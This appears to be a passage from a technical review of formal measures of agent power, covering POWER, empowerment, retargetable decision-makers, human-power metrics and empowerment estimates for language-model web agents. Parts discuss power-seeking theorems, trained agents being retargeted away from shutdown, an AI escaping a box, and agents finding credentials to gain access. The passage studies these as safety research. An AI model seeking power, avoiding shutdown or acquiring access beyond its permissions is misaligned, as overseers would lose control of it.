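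The roles of agent and environment can also be reversed. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* defines an agent's plasticity as a measure of how much its observations can influence its actions. The paper proves that the agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. If two flatmates respond only to each other, each can influence the other only as much as the other is open to influence. The paper also proves that the information flowing in the two directions adds up to the total information that the two sequences of signals share. If each flatmate votes for jazz or rock every evening, their two sequences of votes over ten evenings can share at most 10 bits. If one flatmate votes unpredictably and the other always copies that vote, all 10 bits flow from the first to the second, leaving none for the other direction.

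Stavrianos's *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* extends POWER to games that several players play once. Turner, who supervised the project, first considered assuming that all the other players act to minimize a player's reward, which would have resembled the minimax value in chess. The definition they adopted instead holds the other players' actual strategies fixed. A player's POWER is the highest expected reward that any action could bring against those strategies, averaged over the player's possible goals.

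The main result is that in a constant-sum game, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, the players' POWER adds up to at least that total. Each player's best response earns at least as much as the player's actual strategy, so total POWER is at least the total of actual rewards. The two totals are equal exactly when every player is already playing a best response. The strategies then form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing strategy alone.

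In a guessing game, for example, one player hides a coin in the left or right hand, and the other guesses which. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, so the rewards always add up to 1.

| Hider chooses left | Guesser says left | Guesser's POWER | Hider's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 50% of the time | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 100% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
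| 50% | 100% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

In the first row, the hider favours the left hand, so the guesser could win 80% of the time by always saying left. If the hider learns to use both hands equally, as in the second row, the guesser's POWER falls to 0.5, although the guesser hasn't changed. The hider's POWER stays at 0.5, because it depends only on how the guesser plays.

Stavrianos generalises from the theorem to say that as players improve, they leave their opponents fewer mistakes to exploit, and POWER becomes scarcer. The third row shows that this doesn't hold for every kind of improvement. There the guesser has learned to exploit the hider's habit and wins 80% of the time, up from 50% in the first row. But the guesser now always says left, which is completely predictable, so the hider's POWER rises from 0.5 to 1. Improvement is sure to reduce the opponent's POWER to its minimum only if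 the player learns a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

A chess player's POWER depends on the opponent's skill but not on the player's own, because the measure assumes that the player uses the best strategy. Stavrianos gives the example of two beginners, who each have the power to win because the best strategy would easily beat the other player. A beginner has much less POWER against a grandmaster.

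If players share a goal, a partner's skill can raise a player's POWER instead. Stavrianos suspected that when all players have identical rewards, each has as much POWER as in the best case, but that requires them to coordinate. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and both get 1 if they pass safely and 0 if they crash. If each tosses a coin to choose left or right, neither can do better by changing strategy alone, and each has a POWER of 0.5. If one reliably keeps left, the other's POWER rises to 1.

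## Where limited planning ability enters

In Stavrianos's example, each of two chess beginners has the power to win because some strategy would beat the other player. By the same reasoning, anyone buying a lottery ticket has the power to win the jackpot, because one possible policy is to pick the winning ticket. That would be an odd thing to say, and Turner and colleagues use the lottery example in an appendix to raise this problem for their own measure.

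Suppose the shop has 1,000 cards, exactly one of which wins a reward of 1. If the printer fixed the winning card in advance, the best policy always wins, while someone who picks blindly wins one time in 1,000. If a random draw after the sale determines the winner, every policy wins one time in 1,000, so the optimal value is 0.001. The odd result arises only when a winning card already exists and the buyer can't tell which it is.

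The buyer lacks information that no amount of thought would supply, whereas a robot that can't solve the puzzle on the door of the safe can see everything it needs. A modeller can account for the buyer's missing information by taking the maximum only over policies that depend on what the buyer can observe. The same restriction doesn't account for the robot's failure, because the policy "press the buttons that the puzzle specifies" depends only on what the robot can see, so it stays in the set of allowed policies however badly the robot reasons.

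In a short talk, TurnTrout gave a more dramatic example, in which a dozen soldiers are about to shoot someone. Human brains are not secure systems, so the victim could probably incapacitate everyone watching with some strange series of twitches. Optimal policies would begin with those twitches, so the victim's average optimal value is still high. TurnTrout's preferred solution was to ask how well a particular learning algorithm could achieve many different goals, given what it has observed so far. This excludes policies that aren't "cognitively accessible".

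### A function from goals to policies

Turner and colleagues formalise this with a function called pol, which takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns a policy. Informally, it is the best policy the agent knows about for that goal. Policy-relative POWER replaces the optimal value in the definition of POWER with the value under this policy:

POWER_pol(s) = (1 − gamma)/gamma × E[V_pol(s) − R(s)]

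V_pol(s) is the value of state s under the reward function R when the agent follows the policy that pol returns for R. The transition probabilities are still those of the real environment. If pol returns an optimal policy for every reward function, the result is ordinary POWER.

In the example, an agent makes two choices and then stays where it ends up. It has 10^(10^10) actions in every state, which is 1 followed by ten billion zeros. At the start, half the actions lead to a left-hand state and half to a right-hand state. From the left-hand state, half lead to outcome 1 and half to outcome 2. From the right-hand state, one action leads to outcome 3, another leads to outcome 4, and all the others lead to outcome 5.

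An agent that tries actions at random in a simulator will soon know how to reach outcomes 1, 2 and 5. It has practically no chance of ever finding the other two. With uniform independent rewards, and a gamma close to 1 for the start state, the averages are:

| Agent | Start | Left-hand state | Right-hand state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Knows how to reach outcomes 1, 2 and 5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
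| Optimal | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

Each entry is the average of the highest reward among the outcomes the agent can deliberately choose between. From the start, the partly informed agent can choose between three outcomes and the optimal agent can choose between five. The random agent doesn't respond to its goal, so it gets the average reward of a single state.

The ranking of the two next states reverses between the second row and the third. An optimal agent has more POWER on the right, where it can choose among three outcomes instead of two. The partly informed agent knows of only one outcome on the right, so it has more POWER on the left. Limited planning ability can therefore change which of two situations gives an agent more power, as well as lower the numbers overall.

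The reversal lasts only until the agent has learned enough about the available actions. If the right-hand state had only 1,000 actions, an agent that tried them at random, with repeats, would average 0.531 there after 100 tries, 0.677 after 1,000, and 0.749 after 5,000. The right-hand state would pass the left-hand state's 2/3 after about 880 tries, with no change in the environment.

### Patience and search depth

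POWER already contains one number that looks like a limit on planning, the discount rate gamma. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, ran experiments on POWER with Simon Suo's help and describes the discount rate as the agent's "planning horizon". In their mazes, an agent with a low gamma has about equal POWER at every junction. With a high gamma, the agent's POWER is concentrated in a few junctions near the centre, from which no cell is far away.

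Harris computed every policy by value iteration, an algorithm that finds the optimal policy for a given reward function and discount rate. Even the agents with the lowest gamma therefore plan perfectly, with knowledge of the whole maze. They are short-sighted only in that they give little weight to distant rewards.

The following example shows the difference between impatience and shallow search. A robot stands in a hall next to a room that gives a reward of 0.5 per step. Another room gives a reward of 1 per step but is four steps away, along a corridor that gives no reward. On the scale of POWER, the near room has a value of 0.5 and the far room has a value of gamma³.

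- An impatient robot with a gamma of 0.5 plans perfectly. The far room is worth 0.125 to it, so it enters the near room and gets 0.5, the best possible result for its goal.
- A patient robot with a gamma of 0.95 looks only three steps ahead. It sees nothing but an empty corridor, so it also enters the near room and gets 0.5, although the far room would have given it 0.857.

If the far room gave a reward of 5 per step, the impatient robot would walk there, because 5 × 0.125 = 0.625 is more than 0.5. The patient robot would still stay near the hall, however large the far room's reward. A modeller who used a low gamma to represent poor planning would therefore describe a robot that gets what it wants, when the real robot misses most of what it wants. Policy-relative POWER can distinguish poor planning from impatience, because the function pol can return whatever policy a three-step search finds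 while gamma stays at 0.95 in the rest of the formula.

Harris also writes that POWER always rises with the planning horizon, because a far-sighted agent considers more options. This is true in mazes where the agent can rest in any cell, as in these experiments, but not in general. For example, the POWER of the base next to the lookout falls as gamma rises.

### A limited repertoire

Empowerment has no discount rate, but its horizon poses a similar difficulty because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with it. With four actions, there are about a billion 15-step sequences, and no animal considers them all. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv therefore limit how many sequences an agent can retain in *Impoverished Empowerment*.

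The agent moves north, south, east or west on a grid. It examines every short sequence of moves, then groups sequences with similar results and keeps one from each group. In one test with three-step sequences, the 64 possible sequences led to 16 different cells. An agent allowed 16 sequences kept one for each cell and so lost no empowerment. An agent allowed only 12 kept none for the four cells that could be reached in the most ways.

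To plan further ahead, the agent extends each retained sequence by a few steps, selects again and repeats. If it builds 15-step sequences in three rounds of five steps, retaining 16 sequences each time, it examines 33,792 sequences instead of a billion. The results include long straight runs in all four directions, which go much further than a single round could. Salge and colleagues report the argument that this makes empowerment more cognitively plausible.

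It is less plausible as a model of what an agent fails to find. On open ground, nine of the 64 three-step sequences end in any given cell next to the start, and only one ends three cells due north. An agent that learned by trying sequences at random would usually discover the neighbouring cells first. Anthony and colleagues' agent forgets those cells first and keeps the ones that random trials are least likely to reach. When limited to four of the 4,096 six-step sequences, it typically kept four whose end points no other sequence reached. This makes sense for an agent that searches exhaustively and has a small memory, but real agents can't search exhaustively.

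Fixing the number of sequences also makes empowerment a poor measure of situations. If an agent can keep four sequences, and noise doesn't interfere, it has 2 bits of empowerment wherever at least four different results are possible, whether in a cupboard or an open field. In this study, Anthony and colleagues gave up using empowerment to rate states and used it to select useful sequences of actions instead.

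The limit can also be on an agent's resources. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines "feasible empowerment" as the channel capacity over only those action sequences that fit an initial budget. In the three-by-three room without the wall, a robot in the centre has a two-step empowerment of 3.17 bits. If each move uses one unit of battery, waiting uses none and the robot has one unit left, it can reach only five cells, and its feasible empowerment is 2.32 bits. This doesn't capture poor planning, because the capacity is still calculated using the best pattern of choices among the remaining sequences, even if the robot would never come up with that pattern.

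### An inaccurate model of the world

An agent can also plan perfectly with false beliefs. The robot in the hall with the sticky door might believe that the right-hand door always opens, and never revise this belief. It would then press right whenever the workshop's reward is higher than the store room's, even when the delay makes left the better choice.

With uniform independent rewards and a gamma of 0.8, the hall has a POWER of 2/3 (0.667) in the robot's own model and 0.647 in the real building. The robot actually obtains 0.635, averaged over its goals. This is policy-relative POWER, because the robot's false belief determines its policy and the real door determines the result.

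If someone calculated POWER inside the robot's model, the robot's measured power would rise as it became overconfident. Other errors would lower the measure. For example, the agent that doesn't know about outcomes 3 and 4 underestimates what the right-hand state offers. A measure computed from an agent's beliefs can still explain its choices, since it acts on those beliefs, but it is an unreliable measure of what the agent can bring about.

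### Specifying the function for a real agent

Policy-relative POWER can account for shallow search, ignorance and false beliefs, because all of these can go into pol. But it is hard to find out what pol is. In the example with the huge action set, Turner and colleagues stipulate it.

After TurnTrout's talk, Daniel Filan objected that a trained agent is usually the product of a learning algorithm and not a function of a goal. A network that has learned to play an Atari game just plays it. The network may represent a goal somewhere, and changing some of its numbers might give it a different goal, but it isn't obvious which change would do that. TurnTrout agreed that this would be a serious problem for implementing the measure. For the time being, he considered the measure a conceptual tool, useful for understanding what people mean by power even if one can't neatly separate a person into a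 goal and an algorithm.

The function is counterfactual even for an agent that does accept goals, because it requires a policy for every goal in the distribution, including goals the agent will never have. Another commenter on Harris's work imagined a superhuman paperclip maker that is useless at everything else, and pointed out that most people would still call it powerful. Policy-relative POWER would not rate it as powerful, because with uniform independent rewards any agent that ignores its goal scores only 1/2. The average rises when an agent adapts to many goals, and great skill at a single goal barely affects it.

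An agent's power also depends on how much effort it can spend. Ben Pace asked TurnTrout how to determine which solutions a given person or AI system could find. TurnTrout suggested limiting the algorithm's data or stopping its search after a certain time, but said he had no clean answer yet. Suppose the robot at the safe can't derive the ten-press sequence from the puzzle but can check candidates in its head. If its time runs out, it guesses one of the remaining candidates. With time to check 100 of the 1,024 candidates, its expected value is about 0.05. With time for 512 it is 0.27, and with time for all of them it is the optimal 0.54. Each time limit gives a different pol, and so a different amount of power, for the same robot and safe.

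The behaviour of a system that takes instructions also depends on the form of the request. Jiao and colleagues' chess network, for example, follows a stronger or weaker policy depending on the rating given as input. A language model receives its goals as text, and two wordings of the same goal may lead to different behaviour. A modeller could use an ordinary wording, average over many or search for the best one. Searching for the best wording reintroduces a maximum, over prompts instead of policies.

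The function pol also changes as an agent learns, which Turner and colleagues see as an advantage. They say a bounded agent gains power both by moving to better states and by improving pol. Rob Miles had asked TurnTrout how power could ever increase if an agent that can think of a plan for getting out of a box already has whatever lies outside. TurnTrout called this the big issue with using optimal value. A power-maximising agent with consistent beliefs doesn't expect to gain any power. But an agent would gain power if escape seemed too hard for it and someone let it out.

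Learning creates a further ambiguity. The commenter with the paperclip example also argued that if power means having options, babies should have more of it than adults, because every decision in a finite life closes off others. Harris accepted the reasoning. Policy-relative POWER can give the more usual answer, that adults have more power, because a baby can't carry out most of the policies in question. But while the baby has close to no power if pol describes only what it can do today, it may again have more than an adult if pol describes what this child would achieve over a lifetime of learning.

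### Replacing optimality with retargetability

The theorems about optimal policies don't need pol, but they cover only agents that plan perfectly. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli keep the conclusion but replace optimality with a condition on how an agent's choices change when its settings change.

Suppose a parameter, such as a utility function, influences the agent's decision. The agent is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if a fixed relabelling of the parameter turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. Then, among all relabelled versions of any setting, at least as many favour B as favour A. If there are n such relabellings, and they never produce the same version twice, at least n times as many favour B as favour A.

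Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Pac-Man, who can die by being caught by a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. An agent that picks the highest utility chooses death in two of them. In each of those two, swapping the utility of death with that of either the cherry or the apple makes the agent choose survival, which gives four different assignments in which it survives.

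The same count is possible for agents that choose in other ways:

| How the agent chooses | Survival more likely | Equally likely | Death more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Lowest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Probability proportional to the exponential of utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Better of two outcomes drawn at random | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| At random among outcomes with a utility of at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
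| At random, ignoring utility | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always death | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Only the last agent fails the condition. An agent that minimises utility passes as easily as one that maximises it, so the condition doesn't measure skill, and the theorem applies far beyond optimal agents. In the forum post *Parametrically retargetable decision makers tend to seek power*, Turner describes retargetability as the key mechanism behind the original results and calls the focus on optimal policies "a red herring for alignment".

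The agents in the table are limited in how they choose among outcomes, but all can bring about whichever outcome they choose. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge this difference in a footnote about an agent that selects a final outcome at random and then carries out a policy that leads to it. They compare this to driving to a random destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random.

Turner and Tadepalli's longest example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player collects keys, swords and other items in a temple full of traps. Suppose the reward depends on which items the agent holds at the end. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never gets out of the first room, whatever the items are worth, so changing their values can't redirect it to other rooms. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms is retargetable, because swapping the values of the key and the sword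 can make it fetch the sword instead. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, a much better explorer, to be even more retargetable, and they speculate that more impressive algorithms are generally more retargetable.

Whether the theorem applies to an agent with limited abilities therefore depends partly on those abilities. Turner and Tadepalli prove that it does apply to one simple learner. The learner tries the game's five possible first actions for a fixed number of rounds, exploring at random some of the time, and then picks the action with the highest estimated reward. For any single action, at least four times as many relabelled reward functions favour the other four actions together as favour that one. The proof doesn't require the learner to find the best action. Turner and Tadepalli also conjecture that a procedure that gradually approaches a retargetable one will show the same tendencies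 after some finite time. If this is true, it would cover many planners that stop early.

In the environment with the huge action set, a very patient optimal agent goes right for 3/5 of goals, because three of the five outcomes are there. The partly informed agent chooses only among outcomes 1, 2 and 5, so it goes left for 2/3 of goals. This agent is also retargetable, but from right to left. It tends towards the larger set of outcomes that it knows how to reach, which here means choosing the state with less POWER but more policy-relative POWER.

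The conclusion about seeking power needs this extra step because Turner and Tadepalli still define power by average optimal value. A limited agent seeks power in their sense if it moves to states from which an optimal agent could achieve a lot. An agent that tends to move to states where it can reach more outcomes will also tend to seek power in this sense if the outcomes it can reach are spread in roughly the same way as all the possible outcomes. Retargetability alone doesn't guarantee that they are spread this way.

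Comparing options by which one scores higher in most versions of a parameter doesn't always produce a ranking, because the comparisons can form a circle. A commenter on Turner's post gave an example with three options and three versions. The first option scores 1, 2 and 3 in the three versions, the second scores 3, 1 and 2, and the third scores 2, 3 and 1. The first beats the second in two of the three versions, the second beats the third in two, and the third beats the first in two. The commenter proposed adding up each option's scores over all versions instead, and suspected that the main results about power would still hold. Turner welcomed the contribution.

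Thorstad's objection to predicting an agent's behaviour from relabelled goals still applies as well. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the theorem's results as tendencies across possible objectives, "not facts about any fixed agent". In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) also criticises what he calls designer neutrality. He argues that the original theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build an agent, so we can't use them to work out what is likely to happen given the choices those people will make.

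Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, narrow the set of goals to those that training leaves open. Many goals give the same rewards on the training data and differ only in situations the agent has not yet met. Krakovna and Kramar show that switching between such goals can retarget a trained agent away from shutdown in a new situation. Consistency with training is a better reason to take the other goals seriously than the fact that someone could relabel the states. It still leaves open how well the agent could pursue whichever goal it learned.

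## Measures computed from how an agent actually behaves

One way to estimate how well an agent could pursue a goal is to start from how it actually chooses, including its mistakes. Policy-relative POWER does this in theory but doesn't specify where the policies come from. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) takes them from a model of human behaviour. Heitzig and Potham want to build AI systems that keep people powerful, so they measure the power of a person. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) revises the measure and derives most of its form from axioms.

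### Individual power

The calculation starts with a list of goals that a person might have. Each goal is a set of states, such as all the states in which the person is in the garden. For a state s and a goal g, C(s, g) is the probability that the person would reach g from s if they pursued it with the abilities they have, discounted for delay. Heitzig and Potham call this a capability, but it depends on the situation as well as the person, so "attainment chance" is a clearer name. Individual power is the logarithm of a sum of attainment chances, each raised to an exponent ζ (zeta):

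I(s) = log2 Σ C(s, g)^ζ

Suppose a person has the two buttons from before, one for the garden and one for the library. The only goals are to be in one of these places, and delay doesn't matter. With an exponent of 2, four people in this situation have the following individual power:

| Person | Attainment chance, garden | Attainment chance, library | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses the correct button | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |
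| Presses the wrong button one time in ten | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 bits |
| Always goes to the garden | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 bit |

Empowerment is still 1 bit and POWER still 2/3 in every row. Individual power differs between these people although their buttons are the same, and it would also be higher for a chess grandmaster than for a novice in the same position. But it doesn't separate the effect of the agent from the effect of the environment. The person who always goes to the garden gets 0 bits, and so would a perfect chooser in a building without a library button.

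The value is negative because the table leaves out the person's starting state. The 2026 definition requires every state to belong to some goal, which keeps individual power at 0 or above, but Heitzig and Potham drop this requirement in their small examples.

### What the axioms fix

Four of the axioms for combining goals together imply that individual power is a function of a sum over goals. Under these axioms, power does not depend on which goal has which chance of being attained, and it rises continuously with each chance. A goal with the same chance in two situations does not affect which situation ranks higher, and adding an unreachable goal does not change power.

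Three more axioms determine the functions involved. Under the fifth, a preference for reliability, power rises if some chance moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. Under the sixth, multiplying all attainment chances by the same factor, as a delay does, never reverses a ranking. Together, the fifth and sixth require a power function with an exponent above 1. Under the seventh, power in two games that don't affect each other adds up, which produces the logarithm. For example, a person who can choose among four goals in one game and eight in the other can attain 32 combinations, so their power is 2 bits plus 3 bits, or 5 bits. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham had still called their choice of the logarithm "somewhat arbitrary".

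The exponent matters when outcomes are uncertain. For example, an exponent of 1 gives 1 bit both to a choice between two certain outcomes and to a choice between two coin tosses that together cover four outcomes. An exponent of 2 gives the first choice 1 bit and the second 0. Heitzig and Potham favour 2 because it makes the scale symmetrical. With k goals, full control gives log2 k bits and pure chance gives minus log2 k bits.

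The axioms for the attainment chance are less restrictive. They leave two functions open, and Heitzig and Potham pick the simplest pair, which they describe as a pragmatic choice. The modeller also chooses the list of goals. Ten variants of one goal can count ten times as much as a single version of another, and Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this allows distortion and manipulation. They suggest treating every state as a goal, but then the result depends on the encoding again.

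### Limited rationality and expectations

Calculating a person's chance of attaining each goal requires a model of how they would act if they had that goal. In the model Heitzig and Potham propose, the person follows a habit with some probability, and this habit can reflect social norms. Otherwise they choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of β times its value. If β is 0, they are equally likely to choose any option, and if it is infinite, they always choose the best one. β can vary between states, since people think better in some situations than in others.

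Suppose a robot offers a person a menu on which each item fulfils a different goal. The value of an item is 1 if it fulfils the person's goal and 0 otherwise. With β at 3 and an exponent of 2, the results are:

| Items on the menu | Chance of picking the wanted one | Individual power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.86 bits | 1 bit |
| 19 | 0.53 | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
| 100 | 0.17 | 1.51 bits | 6.64 bits |
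| 400 | 0.05 | −0.12 bits | 8.64 bits |

Heitzig and Potham derive a formula for the number of items at which individual power peaks, (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), which gives about 19 here. A person facing 400 items has less individual power than a person with no choice. For a more careful chooser, with a higher β, the peak would come at a longer menu.

The same change to a situation can raise one person's power and lower another's. In another example from the paper, a person orders a robot to do A or B, and the robot either obeys at once or first asks for confirmation. If the confirmation doesn't match the order, the robot starts again. With a discount rate of 0.99, a person who errs one time in ten has an attainment chance of 0.891 without confirmation and 0.964 with it, so individual power rises from 0.67 to 0.89 bits. For someone who never errs, the extra step only adds delay, and individual power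 falls from 0.97 to 0.94 bits.

The person chooses according to what they believe others will do, but their chance of attaining a goal depends on what the others actually do, as far as the robot can predict it. For example, a driver who expects oncoming cars to keep left will keep left too, which works only if the expectation is correct.

The 2025 version instead assumes that the person expects the robot to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out. Suppose a robot plans to bring tea if someone presses one button and coffee if they press the other, but hasn't labelled the buttons. For all the person knows, either button could bring the wrong drink, so they press at random and have −1 bit of power. Once the robot commits to its plan by labelling the buttons, a perfectly rational person has 1 bit, although the plan hasn't changed.

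Heitzig and Potham write that this assumption is "not for realism". It gives a robot that tries to increase human power a reason to make commitments. The 2026 result on commitments uses a milder assumption, that the person assigns some probability to every action the robot hasn't ruled out. If a modeller chooses part of the behaviour model for its effect on a robot, the resulting number describes the person less faithfully.

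Heitzig and Potham also tested the 2025 measure in a small grid world where a locked door separated a person from part of the grid. In all five training runs, a robot trained to increase the person's power learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. It did this without knowing which cell the person wanted to reach and without changing the person's abilities.

### Individual power, goal revelation and empowerment

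In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connected individual power to empowerment through a quantity they call goal revelation. This is the mutual information between a person's goal and the sequence of states that follows, or how much an observer of those states could learn about which goal the person was pursuing. They prove a chain of inequalities:

floor set by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ realised influence ≤ empowerment

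Realised influence is the directed information from the person's actions to the states under the policy the person actually follows. Empowerment is the maximum of this directed information over all policies.

Goal revelation can't exceed realised influence because a goal affects the states only through the actions. Realised influence equals goal revelation plus the information that the actions carry about the states once the goal is known. The second part comes from randomness in the person's choices.

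The floor comes from an imagined observer who guesses that the person wanted whatever they ended up with. If the goals are equally likely and no sequence of states fulfils two of them, this guess is right at least as often as the average attainment chance. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts an upper limit on how often the guess is wrong into an upper limit on the observer's remaining uncertainty about the goal. The floor rises with individual power and reaches the maximum, log2 of the number of goals, when every goal is certain to succeed.

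Individual power itself can be larger than empowerment, so it doesn't belong at the bottom of the chain. If each of the two buttons leads to the wrong place one time in ten and the person chooses perfectly, individual power with an exponent of 1 is 0.85 bits and empowerment is 0.53. Heitzig and Potham prove that with this exponent, a fully rational person who makes a single choice among actions always has at least as much individual power as empowerment, if the goals are the separate outcomes. This can fail for people who make mistakes.

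None of the inequalities holds in reverse, as the garden and the library show if both goals are equally likely and the buttons work perfectly:

| Person | Floor | Goal revelation | Realised influence | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses the correct button | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Presses the wrong button one time in ten | 0.30 | 0.53 | 1 | 1 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always goes to the garden | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
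| Always presses the wrong button | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The coin-tosser's actions fully determine where they end up but carry no information about what they wanted. The person in the last row never gets what they want, but an observer who knows their habit can infer the goal perfectly.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that reassigning the outcomes among the goals never changes goal revelation, so even maximal goal revelation doesn't guarantee that a person attains any goal. The last row could describe someone whose buttons an electrician swapped overnight. The swap leaves optimal value unchanged, but individual power collapses until the person learns the new wiring.

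Empowerment can exceed goal revelation by any amount. With the board of seven switches, the person has 9 bits of empowerment and reveals nothing about which room they want. But someone with four possible goals can reveal at most 2 bits, however well they act, so a large gap isn't a sign of poor skill.

### Random environments

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared the quantities in ordinary cases by generating 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In each of the 50,000 states, a person chooses once among eight actions. Every action has its own random probabilities of leading to each of five outcomes, which are also the five possible goals. The person always takes the action most likely to reach the goal.

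Mean empowerment was 0.585 bits, mean goal revelation 0.497 bits and the mean floor 0.274 bits. Realised influence equalled goal revelation because the person never acts at random. An observer starts with 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the goal. On average, 1.687 of those bits remained because different actions can lead to the same outcome, and 0.138 because the same action was sometimes best for two goals.

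Empowerment and goal revelation had the same best state in 57.8% of environments, and goal revelation and the floor in 41.8%. Two unrelated measures would have the same best state out of 50 only 2% of the time. The disagreements were also small. On average, the state with the most goal revelation ranked above 98.3% of states in empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues nevertheless liken the rates of agreement to a coin flip and call the measures "far from interchangeable".

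The simulation made the measures more likely to agree, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out. Every outcome was somebody's possible goal, so there were no useless switches, and no one had swapped any buttons. The simulated people also chose perfectly, so the results don't show how much the measures would differ for people with limited ability.

Like policy-relative POWER, individual power depends on what people would do for goals they don't have, so it is hard to measure from records of real behaviour. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive a second lower bound on goal revelation that needs only the rate at which people attain the goal they are pursuing and the average number of listed goals that a sequence of states fulfils. If users of a system have four possible goals, attain theirs 80% of the time and fulfil one goal per session on average, they reveal at least 0.96 bits. Users who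 always fulfil exactly one goal, but never the one they wanted, still reveal at least 0.42 bits, so the bound is informative about power only when combined with the success rate.

### Effective empowerment of language-model agents

Realised influence can also be estimated from recordings of an agent, without a model of its goals. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) does this for language models that play text games and use websites. Its measure, effective empowerment, is how much information an agent's current action carries about a later state when the agent follows its own policy, averaged over the situations it meets. The later state is a random number of steps ahead, and a discount rate makes distant states less likely.

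Counting how often each action leads to each state doesn't work well for text, where many sentences can describe the same state. Song and colleagues therefore convert states and actions into lists of numbers and train a neural network to match each moment to the state that later followed it, once using the present state alone and once using the state and the action together. The average improvement from knowing the action is their estimate of the mutual information between the action and the later state. The estimate can be slightly negative, although true mutual information can't.

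In two games small enough for direct calculation, the estimates were typically off by 0.06 bits for a grid world and 0.16 bits for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. Song and colleagues also report small errors when another language model had reworded the descriptions. For the Tower of Hanoi, this is hard to reconcile with their appendix, which shows that rewording lowered the average estimate from 0.223 to 0.025 bits. Direct calculation gave 0.295 bits.

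These figures come from the version published at the ICML conference in 2026. The models tested include OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. All have since been superseded, so the results are more useful for testing the measure than for describing current agents.

In each run of the games, the agent had to reach a randomly chosen goal. Several changes to the agent affected its score:

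- Without instructions to reason in writing before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi.
- Letting the agent see its last three responses raised the score from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits in the Tower of Hanoi.
- Larger versions of Qwen2.5 scored higher, but larger versions of two other model families, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, did not consistently do so.

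Changes to the environment also affected the score. An agent shut in by immovable boxes had very little effective empowerment. It had more when there was a way out, and even more when it could move the boxes.

Song and colleagues also compared the score with channel capacity. As they added boxes to the grid or disks to the puzzle, effective empowerment fell further below capacity, and average reward fell with it. The falling reward makes it more plausible that the gap grew because the agents were struggling, though the gap alone wouldn't prove this.

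### Web browsing

The larger test used WebArena, a set of working copies of websites on which agents carry out realistic tasks. Song and colleagues compared four models on four sites. On the copies of GitLab and Reddit and on a shop's administration pages, the correlation between effective empowerment and discounted reward was between 0.83 and 0.94, though each figure was computed from only four models. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39, still higher than for simpler measures such as the variety of pages visited (0.16).

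On the shopping site the relationship was flat. The results for the three OpenAI models show this, along with a complication on Reddit:

| Site and model | Effective empowerment | Success rate | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 bits | 4.7% | 0.015 |
| Reddit, GPT-4o | 0.71 bits | 14.2% | 0.054 |
| Reddit, o3 | 0.39 bits | 17.1% | 0.032 |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 bits | 15.5% | 0.070 |
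| Shopping, GPT-4o | 0.69 bits | 12.8% | 0.066 |
| Shopping, o3 | 0.55 bits | 15.0% | 0.059 |

Song and colleagues suggest that the shopping tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. An agent that can reach every page still fails if it compares prices wrongly. On Reddit, o3 succeeded most often of the three but had the lowest effective empowerment. It took more steps, which lowers discounted reward, so the good correlations there partly reflect speed.

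### Better reasoning and wider access

In another experiment, Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from the shop's administration pages, so the agent had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o did this in 137 of 182 runs when it could remember its previous step, but never without that memory. GPT-4o-mini never did it, with or without memory.

Each typing action's score reflects how much that action changed what was likely to happen later. The scores averaged 0.268 bits for valid entries and −0.094 bits for invalid ones. The estimator had no prior information that logging in mattered. Song and colleagues propose using jumps in this score to detect agents that gain more access than intended.

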